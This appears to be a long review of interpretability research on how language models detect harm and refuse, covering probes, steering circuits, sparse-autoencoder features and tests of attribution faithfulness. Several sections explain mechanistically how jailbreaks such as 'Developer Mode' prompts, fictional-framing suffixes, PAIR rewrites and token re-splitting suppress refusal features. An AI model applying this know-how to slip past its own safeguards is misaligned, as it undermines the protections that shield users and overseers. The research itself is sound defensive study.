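For the first job, they trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only the output of one attention or MLP layer. Averaged over layers, probes on attention outputs separated the prompts better in all 36 models, and their advantage was largest in early layers. Probes worked about as well on base models as on their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training doesn't seem to create the ability to recognise harm.

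For the second job, they applied the logit lens to an activation *h* and compared the logits *z* of a set of refusal tokens with those of a set of compliance tokens:

*R*(*h*) = log Σ exp(*z* of each refusal token) − log Σ exp(*z* of each compliance token)

A layer's refusal writing is the change in *R* when the layer adds its output. Its harm-selective writing is the average change on harmful prompts minus the average change on harmless ones. If an MLP raises *R* by an average of 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 2.

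Summed over layers, MLPs wrote more towards refusal words than attention did in all 18 instruction-tuned models. Post-training increased MLP writing in every pair of base and instruction-tuned models, but it increased attention writing in only 12 pairs. To check that MLPs weren't just producing larger changes in every logit, Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies. MLPs' positive writing towards refusal words was 1.10 times the median for the control vocabularies in base models and 4.20 times the median after post-training. For attention, the ratio rose from 0.77 to 1.63.

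MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of 12 tests across three models and four lists of refusal words, the original and three alternatives, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of words. The location of the writing is less certain. In the main comparison, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 per cent of positive MLP writing in base models and 64 per cent after post-training. When both versions received identical plain-text prompts, that share was higher after post-training in only two of six pairs, although total MLP writing was higher in all six.

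In six reasoning models, the MLP layers wrote only weakly to the refusal direction during the chain of thought, then much more strongly just before the visible answer. Information about harm remained readable throughout, so a low refusal readout during reasoning doesn't mean that the model has failed to detect the harm.

A further experiment tested whether attention affects refusal through later MLPs. The researchers ran a harmless prompt but replaced the attention outputs at some middle layers with those from a matched harmful prompt, which usually raised *R*. They then repeated the replacement while holding certain later MLP outputs at their original values. If the first run raised *R* by 10 and the second by only 3, the held MLPs blocked 70 per cent of the effect. They also ran the experiment in reverse, from harmless to harmful, and compared MLPs with attention at the same later layers:

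| Model | Blocked by holding later MLP outputs | Blocked by holding later attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative figure means that holding those outputs fixed made the effect larger. The effect clearly depends more on MLPs than on attention, but the choice of layers matters less than it may appear from the table. In Gemma, a random set of later MLPs blocked 74 to 84 per cent of the effect, compared with 82 to 87 per cent for the chosen set.

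Gemma normally refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts. It refused 58 after the attention replacement, but only 16 when the researchers also held the MLP outputs fixed. Qwen3.5 9B's behaviour barely changed, and holding its MLP outputs fixed blocked less than a fifth of the effect on *R*.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with several smaller networks. In layer 18, the experts contributed +9.5 towards refusal and attention contributed −8.9, while other layers contributed close to zero. The two contributions in layer 18 nearly cancel, so neither alone is a good measure of the layer's net effect.

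### The route that steering takes

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added a refusal vector to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, or subtracted it, and examined which later connections carried the effect to the output. A connection, or edge, runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one.

They estimated each edge's importance with a version of integrated gradients that increases the steering vector from zero to full strength in ten steps. Then they kept the most important edges and set all the others to their unsteered values. About 10 per cent of the edges recovered 85 per cent of steering's effect on the model's word choices. In Gemma, that was 900 of 8,790 edges. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect.

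The researchers also tried steering vectors from two training methods in Gemma and Llama. These vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with the difference of means and with each other, yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more. Quite different directions can therefore affect refusal through much the same components.

To find out how the vector acts on those components, they blocked parts of its influence and measured the average loss of steering success:

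| What the researchers blocked | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.83% |
| All changes to value vectors | 64.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on value vectors | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17% |

Steering therefore works mainly by changing what the heads copy rather than where they attend. The attention shift in Qwen 1.8B seems to conflict with this, but that experiment added a suffix, whose tokens compete for attention. Cheng and colleagues instead add the same vector at every position. Adding the same amount to every attention logit doesn't change the softmax output, so some of the vector's effect on the attention weights may cancel out.

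The results behind these averages also vary widely between models and tasks. In Llama, blocking the direct effect on value vectors removed 86 per cent of the steering that causes refusal, but 38 per cent of the steering that prevents it. For MLPs, the figures were 50 and 76 per cent. Cheng and colleagues note that they didn't examine the MLPs closely and tested only one steering layer per model.

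### Where the accounts differ

Both Weng and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues find that attention and later MLPs together produce refusal, but they disagree about how much each contributes. Weng and colleagues find that MLPs contribute the most, while Cheng and colleagues find that value vectors and MLPs matter about equally on average. Siu and colleagues find the largest contributions in attention.

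The studies probably disagree largely because they measure different things. Siu and colleagues measure how the model builds the refusal direction in the middle layers, before most of the late MLP layers' output is added. Weng and colleagues measure support for refusal words, which the final layers affect most. A component can contribute a lot to one and little to the other. Cheng and colleagues add the direction artificially, which bypasses the attention heads that normally produce it.

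In the attention-to-MLP experiments, Weng and colleagues replaced attention outputs only at the position just before the answer. The results show that those outputs influence later MLPs, but again not which words of the prompt the heads drew information from.

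## Which sparse features connect a prompt's wording to refusal?

A researcher who knows that an attention head carried something from a word to the end of the prompt can use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find out what it carried. The SAE breaks the activation at each token into features that often have a readable meaning, such as "infectious disease" or "requests for code". The researcher can then ask which features, at which tokens, raise or lower the refusal score later on. For some prompts, the features found this way make sense. But small sets of features whose labels have no visible link to safety can also bring back a refusal.

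### How a feature gets its label

Every SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector *e* determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector *d* is what the feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the activation. In the simplest design, the feature's strength on an activation *h* is

*f* = *e*·*h* + *b*, or 0 if that sum is negative

where *b* is a learned constant. The rebuilt activation is the sum of *f* × *d* over all features, plus another constant.

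Suppose *e* = (1, 0, 1), *b* = −4 and *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the toy safety direction *v* from earlier. On the activation (2, 1, 5), *e*·*h* is 7, so the feature has a strength of 3 and adds 3 to the score on *v*. On (2, 1, 1), *e*·*h* is 3, which is less than the 4 that *b* subtracts, so the feature stays off.

A feature in an early layer can raise the refusal score through the indirect paths described earlier, even if its direction is orthogonal to the refusal direction.

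To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and usually use a language model to summarise what they have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes these labels for many open models. The labels are a more elaborate form of the top-token list and share some of its problems.

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the first attention layer of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, using 1,500 harmful prompts that all began "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario". One feature activated most strongly on the word "here", always in that opening. The model processes text from left to right, so the feature's activation at "here" can depend only on that word and what comes before it, not on "hypothetical". Someone reading the passages might mislabel the feature "hypothetical framing" because they can see the rest of the sentence.

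Aswal and Hudelot put this feature in a "junk" group of features that respond mainly to boilerplate, punctuation and common function words. Of the 473 features active enough to study, 339 were junk and 134 were "rich", which means they responded to recognisable subject matter. Even the rich features each responded strongly to several categories of harm, so none was specific to one.

A feature's label also depends on which evidence the researcher looks at. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a feature in an OpenAI model that was activated most by passages of long political argument. The logit lens gave words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and amplifying the feature made the model write aggressive, inflammatory text. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature, but someone who had seen only the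 passages might have called it "politics".

### Features that could cause a refusal

A short research project in 2025 looked for early features that lead to refusal in Gemma 2 2B. It started from the refusal score *R*, which is the last token's score on the refusal direction at layer 15. The researchers took the gradient of *R* with respect to the layer-5 activation at each token. Its dot product with a feature's decoder vector estimates the change in *R* for each unit of the feature. Adding up over the prompt gives one number per feature:

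relative gradient of feature *i* = Σ*ₜ* *gₜ*·*dᵢ*

where *gₜ* is the gradient at token *t*. The researchers ranked features by this number. They then added the top ones to the layer-5 activations at the prompt's tokens, one feature at a time, and let the model answer. The amount was usually the greatest strength on record for that feature.

One prompt asked for a strategy for hugging a person, which Gemma normally answers. The top-ranked features included those for sexual content, sexual violence and domination, and the researchers could make the model refuse by adding such features. Features for greetings, farewells and social gestures ranked at the bottom. The top features plausibly make the request look harmful, while the bottom ones make it look innocent.

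For another prompt, which asked how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, the top features concerned death, infectious disease and apocalypse. Adding the infectious disease feature made Gemma refuse on the grounds that the experiment might create a "potentially dangerous pathogen". The wording of the refusal therefore changed with the feature, whereas adding the refusal direction itself produces refusals without that connection. For a third prompt, about getting a client to pay for a service, the features concerned scams and fakes.

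The researchers said they cherry-picked all three prompts behind these results. They wrote the prompts to be close to the border between refusal and compliance, where a push towards one concept can change the outcome. They didn't expect the method to find readable features for prompts far from that border, and they hadn't tested it on a broad set of prompts.

There is also a difference between causing a refusal and being able to cause one. Gemma answered all three prompts in the normal run, so none of these features had produced a refusal there. The gradient doesn't take account of whether a feature is active. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw this distinction and recommend attribution, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's departure from its usual level. Their version explains the probability of a whole answer. Written for a refusal score instead, it would be

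attribution of feature *i* at token *t* = (*gₜ*·*dᵢ*) × ((*hₜ* − *h̄*)·*dᵢ*)

where *h̄* is the average activation over a large range of prompts.

Suppose a feature for infectious disease would raise *R* by 2 per unit but is at its usual level, so its attribution is 0. A feature for weapons would raise *R* by only 0.5 per unit but is 6 units above its usual level, so its attribution is 3. The gradient alone would rank the disease feature first. That ranking is useful for finding ways to change the model's answer, but attribution is a better guide to why the model gave its answer, within the limits of the straight-line approximation that all gradient methods share.

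Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested attribution on misaligned answers, not on refusals. They sampled good and bad answers to the same prompts and ranked features by the difference in attribution. For a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, they compared the top 100 features with the 100 whose activations differed most between that model and a well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution could change how often the model misbehaved. The same was true of a model that sometimes endorses users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The "provocative" feature ranked first in both models.

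Both methods combine each feature's activations across the prompt's tokens into a single number. This reduces noise, but the number no longer shows which words activated the feature.

### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied prompts that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse. At each layer, they kept the ten features whose decoder vectors were closest to the refusal direction. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature favoured "I", a common first word of a refusal, over the word the model would have begun with if the refusal direction were absent. They selected the top 20. Without the first step, the ranking for Gemma often contained features for creativity and programming syntax, because gradients for a single output word pick up anything that affects that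 word.

Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the set for every category, and the researchers call these refusal features. They treat the rest as harm features. They did not use the labels to divide the features because they consider labels too unreliable to establish what a feature does.

If refusal features depend on harm features, changing the harm features should change the refusal features. Yeo and colleagues multiplied the strengths of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the template tokens at the end of the prompt, where the refusal features are strongest. The refusal features lost 0.48 of their activation in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. Changing sets of random features 100 times as large as the harm set removed 0.05 and 0.19. The probability of a response starting with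 "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama when the harm features were changed, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features.

The random sets are an imperfect comparison. The harm features had been filtered for similarity to the refusal direction, and their average cosine similarity with it was 0.19, close to the refusal features' 0.23. Reversing them therefore directly removes some of the refusal direction from the residual stream, which later refusal features read. Random features mostly point in other directions. A stricter control would use features equally close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm. Multiplying by −3 also gives features negative strengths, which they don't normally have.

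Another result supports the order more directly. When Yeo and colleagues changed the harm features but held the refusal features at their original values, Llama kept refusing almost as before, as expected if the harm features act through the refusal features. In Gemma, the change still had some effect, so harm features there may also influence the answer by another route.

Yeo and colleagues matched each feature to the token where it had the largest estimated effect, excluding template tokens because activations there tend to be large. The matches often look right. For example, they matched a feature for risky behaviour to "overdosing". But because they excluded the template, the chosen word shows where a feature first responds to the prompt, which may not be where it has most of its effect.

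They also tested jailbreaks that reworded a harmful request to sound innocent. When the model answered the reworded request, the refusal features were 73 per cent weaker in Gemma and 40 per cent weaker in Llama than for an explicit version of the same request. When the rewording failed, they were only 18 and 10 per cent weaker. Successful rewordings also weakened the harm features by 49 per cent in Gemma, but by only 10 per cent in Llama, where the refusal features weakened much more.

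To study jailbreaks that add a suffix to an unchanged request, Yeo and colleagues added the suffix one token at a time and recorded how far the refusal features had fallen after each token. In one Gemma example, most of the drop came at the word "fictional". The full suffix reduced the refusal features by an average of 0.72 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. The words with the largest individual effects were plausible framing terms in Gemma, but the list for Llama was noisier.

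Once "fictional" was in the prompt, reversing the harm features had little further effect. Yeo and colleagues infer that some suffix tokens affect refusal features much as switching off the harm features would. The same result could also occur if the refusal features had already lost most of their activation and could not fall much further.

Adding tokens in order also attributes each fall in refusal features to the word that completes a phrase. If a suffix only has an effect when it contains both "purely" and "fictional", the whole effect is attributed to "fictional" because it comes second. This may be why the result looks stronger than that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that single words suggesting fiction lowered refusal by only about 3 percentage points. The two studies also measure different things, and a large fall in refusal features may not change the model's answer.

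### Restoring one refusal at a time

These methods all look for features that matter across many tokens or many prompts. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, instead ask why one particular jailbreak worked. Their method, LOCA, takes a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, then looks for the smallest set of changes inside the model that makes the jailbreak fail.

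LOCA first matches tokens in the plain request to tokens in the jailbreak. The template tokens at the end are identical in both prompts, so it pairs them one to one. For the rest, it stretches the plain request to the jailbreak's length by repeating tokens, or shortens it by skipping some. If the request has 4 tokens and the jailbreak has 12, LOCA pairs each request token with 3 jailbreak tokens.

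Next, it considers changing one feature at one token. The change, a form of activation patching, gives the jailbreak activation *h* the score that its partner *h*′ has on the feature's decoder vector *d*, and leaves everything at right angles to *d* alone:

new activation = *h* + (*h*′·*d* − *h*·*d*) × *d*

If *h* is (2, 1, 5), *d* is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the partner scores 5, the score has to rise from 2 to 5. The new activation is (3.8, 3.4, 5).

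A long jailbreak and a large SAE allow tens of millions of such changes, too many to try individually. LOCA uses a gradient to estimate how much each change would bring the model's prediction for the first word of its answer closer to its prediction for the plain request. It measures the distance between the two predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated benefit, then recomputes the gradient before choosing each subsequent change, because one change can make another unnecessary or more effective.

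In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored the refusal after six to eight changes on average in the early layers. It took about nine changes in Gemma 3 27B, ten in Qwen3 8B and twelve in Gemma 2 2B, and in these three models it worked reliably only from later layers. Two earlier methods, the refusal gradient from the 2025 project and the attribution method of Yeo and colleagues, usually hadn't restored the refusal after 20 changes.

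The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods because they were designed to find features to change at every token, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to make single-token changes. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, LOCA did worse when it averaged gradients over tokens, and also when it chose all 20 changes at once, which suggests that its advantage comes from avoiding both.

It isn't clear how many prompts are behind the Llama result. The text gives 225 eligible pairs, but the caption of the results chart mentions 50 jailbreak requests. For Gemma 3, Kumar and Ahuja used 140 of 438 eligible pairs to save computing time. The jailbreak types are also unevenly represented, because some succeed much more often than others.

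LOCA selected different tokens at different layers. At layer 3 of Llama, they came mostly from the user's message. At layer 7 there was no strong preference, and by layer 15 most were template tokens, although some still came from the message. This fits the earlier evidence that information about the request moves to the end of the prompt by the middle layers. Kumar and Ahuja also report a shift from words to punctuation, but they count every template token as punctuation, so part of that shift results from how they define punctuation.

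Their main example is a jailbreak that tells Llama it is running in a privileged "Developer Mode" and then asks about acquiring firearms illegally. LOCA found two changes at layer 11 that restored the refusal and, in a separate run, five at layer 3:

| Layer | Token | Change in feature | Texts on which the feature is strongest | KL afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Template word "assistant" | +1.50 | The same word after harmful requests | 0.77 |
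| 11 | Closing bracket and full stop | −1.48 | Requests for code | 0.04 |
| 3 | "fabric", from "fabricating" | −0.79 | Generic text with no clear pattern | 4.03 |
| 3 | Template word "assistant" | −0.39 | Newsletters, cookies and log-in pages | 2.71 |
| 3 | Closing bracket and full stop | −0.87 | Full stops in texts about chemical companies | 0.99 |
| 3 | Another full stop | −1.20 | The same feature as in the row above | 0.77 |
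| 3 | End-of-turn marker | +0.70 | The same marker after harmless questions | 0.40 |

At layer 11, the jailbreak weakened a feature that normally responds to harmful requests and strengthened one for programming. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that "Developer Mode" made the request resemble a harmless question about code. The finding about the harm feature comes close to restating the outcome, because it shows that a signal of harm was missing at the end of the prompt but doesn't identify which words removed it.

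Layer 3 is closer to the input words and should be more informative about them, but its feature labels help little. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the patch at "fabricating" shows the model treating invented details as harmless. The texts that activate the feature most strongly have no clear pattern, so its label doesn't support that reading. The last change is even stranger because it restores the refusal by strengthening a feature for harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misinterpreted it.

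Kumar and Ahuja also found that LOCA worked about as well when they paired the tokens of the jailbreak and the plain request at random. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry a similar safety signal, so any of them can supply it. If so, LOCA may identify where in the jailbreak a signal is missing, but it can't show which token of the plain request would have provided it. Many different sets of changes might restore the same refusal, and picking the best change at each step doesn't guarantee the smallest set.

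Kumar and Ahuja also count a refusal as restored when the model's most likely first word matches the first word of its answer to the plain request. That word is often "I", as in "I cannot", but a jailbroken answer can begin the same way. One jailbreak led the model to decline first and then comply, and in another answer the "I" was a Roman numeral. In 102 of the 1,018 eligible pairs for Llama, both answers began with the same word before any patching. Kumar and Ahuja also used an automated classifier to check complete answers for 50 prompts, and LOCA still did better than the other two methods at every layer.

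### Features that a jailbreak silences

A jailbreak could work by switching off a feature that would otherwise have led to refusal, and a list of the most active features would not include it. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, look for such cases with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Around 99 per cent of transcoder features are inactive on any given prompt.

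A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt is relevant to it, or because other features suppress it. Suppose a safety feature becomes active when its encoder's reading reaches 2. A harmful request contributes 6, so the feature is active. If the prompt presents the request as a story, features for fiction might contribute −5. The reading then falls to 1 and the feature becomes inactive, even though the prompt still contains the harmful request. On a heatmap, the suppressed feature would look the same as one that is irrelevant to the prompt, such as a feature for gardening.

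Swain and Dutta measure this suppression by finding every active feature *s* whose decoder vector has a negative dot product with the safety feature's encoder vector:

suppression = Σ*ₛ* |*dₛ*·*e*| × (strength of *s*)

The researchers selected candidate safety features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, then set each to zero while the model responded. They tested 50 candidates in each of five models, and setting them to zero turned at least one refusal into an answer for 78 to 100 per cent of them. Changing one refusal among up to 100 prompts is a weak test, but the strongest features affected as many as 82.5 per cent of the prompts tested.

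Next, they rewrote refused requests with PAIR until the model answered, and compared the same features before and after. They report ten features in each of three instruction-tuned models. Under the jailbreak, 20 of the 30 features weakened, and suppression rose for 19 of those 20. The average activation of one Qwen3 1.7B feature fell the most, from 59.6 to 11.9, while its suppression quadrupled.

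Part of the fall could come from longer prompts. Swain and Dutta average each feature over all the tokens of a prompt, so extra text can lower the average even if nothing suppresses the feature. They avoid this problem in a further experiment by keeping the prompt the same and multiplying the suppressing features by eight. This lowered the safety features' activation by 42 per cent on average and turned 29 per cent of refusals into answers. When they did the same to random active features from the same layers, the corresponding figures were 6 and 5 per cent.

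The score that Swain and Dutta use to rank suppressed features is less convincing. It multiplies how strongly the prompt drives the feature, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often removing it ends a refusal. They express the first two relative to the average, so if both are below average, the two negative values multiply to a positive number. This conflicts with their description of the score as high only when all three quantities are high. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the features they highlight has below-average drive (−0.719) and suppression (−0.684) but a score of 0.353.

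The drive term also depends on suppression, because the encoder computes it from the residual stream after earlier suppressors have added their outputs. In the story example, the drive term would be 1, not 6.

Restoring a single feature rarely restores the refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, Swain and Dutta returned one feature at a time to its level on the refused prompt, and the model refused again in 27 of 182 cases. LOCA does better partly because it can change several features, choosing each after measuring the effect of the last. Both results suggest that a jailbreak weakens many features, so a token map for any one of them would show only part of the wording's effect.

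Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, that jailbreaks mostly silence features. They took jailbreaks that contain the harmful request word for word and compared SAE features at the request's tokens with and without the surrounding text. Since a token's activation depends only on that token and those before it, any difference must come from the text before the request. They kept features that changed consistently over 2,020 pairs of prompts and ranked them by the size of the typical change relative to its spread.

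In Llama 3.1 8B, all of the top 25 features were weaker inside the jailbreak, and only six were active there. The first feature's label, legal questions about freedom of speech and assembly, is plausibly linked to refusal. The labels further down include web links, music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. Four of the 25 have no label because Neuronpedia has no text that activates them.

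Some of these features may be more relevant than their labels suggest. Assogba and colleagues found that many of the passages for the music feature mentioned dangerous behaviour or other sensitive subjects. Moving the selected features together back towards their levels on plain requests raised Llama's safety score from 67.5 to 74.1 out of 100, but slightly weakened its other abilities. The researchers chose features without looking at the labels, and they suggest that earlier attempts to steer models with SAEs did poorly partly because they relied on labels and changed only a handful of features.

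Another possible explanation is that the 19 features that switched off completely all respond to something plain requests share, such as a position near the start of the prompt, which a request loses when other text comes first. Their average strengths on plain requests were almost the same, between 10.7 and 11.1, which would be a strange coincidence if they were separate detectors of musicians, drinks and Java code. Putting harmless text of the same length as the jailbreak text in front of the request would test this explanation. If the same features switched off, the jailbreak's wording would have little to do with it.

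## Do the highlighted tokens really drive the score?

A heatmap can highlight plausible words that didn't drive the score. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the model's computation, and researchers test this by changing the highlighted tokens and measuring the effect. Several standard tests exist, mostly from work on explaining model outputs, but few token maps of safety directions have undergone any of them.

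### Deleting tokens and keeping them

The most common test removes tokens one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly in this order and slowly when the least relevant tokens are removed first. The gap between the two runs measures how well the map separates tokens that affect the score from those that don't. Researchers also keep only the top few tokens to check whether they reproduce the score, or correlate the map with leave-one-out results for every token.

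A deletion test checks only the order of the tokens, so it can't detect a wrong sign. In the earlier example of a single attention head applied to "Imagine", "hack" and "bank", the score is 0.90, and LRP with fixed attention weights ranks "hack" first and "Imagine" last. This map passes easily, because deleting "hack" and then "bank" lowers the score to 0.43 and then 0.20, while deleting "Imagine" and then "bank" raises it to 1.60 and then 2.00. Leave-one-out and AttnLRP rank the words in the same order, so they get identical results, even though they give "Imagine" a negative value and the fixed-weight map gives it a positive one. Correlation doesn't reveal the wrong sign here either, since the fixed-weight map has a correlation of 0.89 with leave-one-out.

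Keeping only "hack" gives a score of 2.00, more than twice the original, because the word then gets all the attention. So a token kept on its own can match or exceed the original score for reasons that don't apply in the full prompt.

All these tests also produce prompts unlike any the model normally reads. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) left the text of harmful prompts unchanged but split it into tokens in unusual ways. A refusal probe that had recognised every prompt in its normal form recognised only 60 per cent after random splitting. If unfamiliar tokens alone can do this, deleting any word may lower a safety score by making the prompt unusual. Splits chosen to hide harm pushed the probe's accuracy below chance; the random splits served as a control for these, and deletion tests need a similar control.

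Redundant words cause a different problem. If either "hack" or "steal" is enough for a score of 5, leave-one-out gives both 0, while a map that gives each 2.5 seems more sensible. Deleting words in order would support that map, because the score drops sharply once both are gone. Low agreement with leave-one-out therefore doesn't always mean a map is wrong.

### Where LRP and leave-one-out disagree

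You et al. judged LRP against leave-one-out, and they fault two of AttnLRP's rules, the one for products and the one for the softmax. Under the product rule, relevance can depend on the order of multiplication. To test whether this happens in a trained network, they built two simplified attention networks, without a softmax, to recognise handwritten digits. The networks shared their weights and computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's maps for the two had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and almost none with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). In a real transformer, the softmax sits between the two products and prevents this reordering, so the experiment shows a flaw in the rule but not how much error it causes in practice.

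They tested the softmax rule on BERT, a 12-layer model, using single sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). For leave-one-out, they hid one token at a time from the model's attention. LRP with fixed attention weights skips the softmax altogether, so comparing it with AttnLRP gives an idea of how much damage the rule does:

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
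|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| LRP with fixed attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, skipping the softmax raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.52. Skipping it only in layers 7 to 12 worked slightly better, at 0.55, while skipping it only in layers 1 to 6 gave 0.29. You et al. conclude that the rule does most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less clearly. The best correlation there was 0.30, from skipping the softmax in the first seven to nine layers, and skipping it in only the last two lowered the correlation to 0.20.

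A different method did best on the deletion gaps. AttnLRP did slightly better than fixed attention on SST, and both kinds of LRP did better than leave-one-out itself on both datasets. The difference is larger on IMDB, where many words in a review may express the same opinion, so that removing one changes little. The researchers also deleted IMDB tokens in blocks of 16, which puts a method that measures single tokens at a disadvantage. Leave-one-out measures what happens when one word is removed, but this doesn't fully show which words matter.

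This result may also apply to partial LRP, which uses the AttnLRP rules. A trace from layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers passes through only the first half of the network, where the softmax rule did little harm in BERT on SST. If Llama behaves like BERT, maps for the wording components at layer 14 should be more reliable than maps that start near the output. This is only a guess, because BERT is a small model of a different kind.

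### Tests with a known answer

Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement, where grammar indicates which word should matter. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys". They collected about 29,000 natural sentences, traced the difference between the logits for the singular and plural verb, and checked how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the verb's subject. The comparison included ALTI-Logit, a related method that treats attention weights as constants and doesn't trace relevance back through MLPs.

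| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP with fixed attention | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random relevances | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama. It also beat fixed attention on BERT, whereas You et al. found the reverse with leave-one-out. On GPT-2 it did worse than both other decomposition methods, and Arras et al. could not explain why. Gradient × input was barely better than chance on Llama and slightly worse than chance on GPT-2.

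The Llama result is encouraging for partial LRP because Pan and colleagues used the same rules on a larger Llama model. But only 39 per cent of the positive relevance in that result fell on the subject, compared with 13 per cent for random relevances, so a heatmap would still colour many other words. The task is also easier than most safety prompts because a single noun determines the answer, whereas jailbreak wording may span several phrases.

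The known answers in a benchmark also have to be correct. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the subjects raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a measure of how highly the subject ranks.

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) is a biology study that comes closer to tracing a safety probe. The researchers trained linear probes to identify cell type in language models that read a cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active. They then used LRP to trace each probe's score back to the genes. Genes that biologists already use as markers ranked far higher than expected by chance, so LRP can recover meaningful input tokens from a probe score.

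Two of their other results are reasons for caution. Relevance was concentrated at the start of the list and fell steadily after that, which could reflect either the importance of the most active genes or a bias towards early positions. When two similar cell types shared a pair of markers, those markers were relevant almost entirely through their interactions with other genes, so keeping only the top tokens would make them look useless.

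For refusals, the nearest equivalent is *Beyond Over-Refusal*, which annotates 580 prompts with the key words that may cause a refusal. One is a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. The researchers used these annotations to examine SHAP, deletion and integrated gradients. The annotations record what a person expects to cause the refusal, so a map that matches them is plausible but not necessarily faithful. The paper's other experiments are more informative. Models answered more harmless prompts when the researchers told them to ignore the identified words or reworded the prompts, although this also risked weakening refusals of harmful ones. These experiments measured changes in the models' answers rather than in the score on a direction.

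### Do attributions predict interventions?

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions to SAE features instead of words. They trained two probes to recognise positive film reviews from SAE features in GPT-2 Small, a linear probe that used all 32,768 features and a small neural network that used only 116. They attributed each probe's output to its features, then increased those 116 features one at a time and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

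For the neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. They predicted the effects of the interventions much less well, with correlations of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.20 for the size of the effect. Their correlations with its sign and size together were all slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. These methods can therefore agree on which features matter and still predict poorly what changing those features does.

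Some of this mismatch would occur even with accurate attribution, because the methods explained the probe while the interventions measured the model's choice of words. A probe can read features that the model hardly uses for its output, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* identified such features. Tests of a safety direction should therefore measure the direction's score and the model's refusals separately.

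In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited the sentences themselves, so they knew the cause. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the only opinion word, the figure was 52 per cent, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that SHAP's scores are computed on the edited sentence, where features that only the deleted word activated are off. Similarly, a token map can't show that a prompt scores low because a word is missing, since it covers only the tokens in the prompt.

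### Why agreement can be empty

For a linear probe, several attribution methods are the same formula. If the score is *s* = *w*·*x* + *b*, changing the *j*th input from its baseline value *x′ⱼ* to *xⱼ* changes the score by

*wⱼ*(*xⱼ* − *x′ⱼ*)

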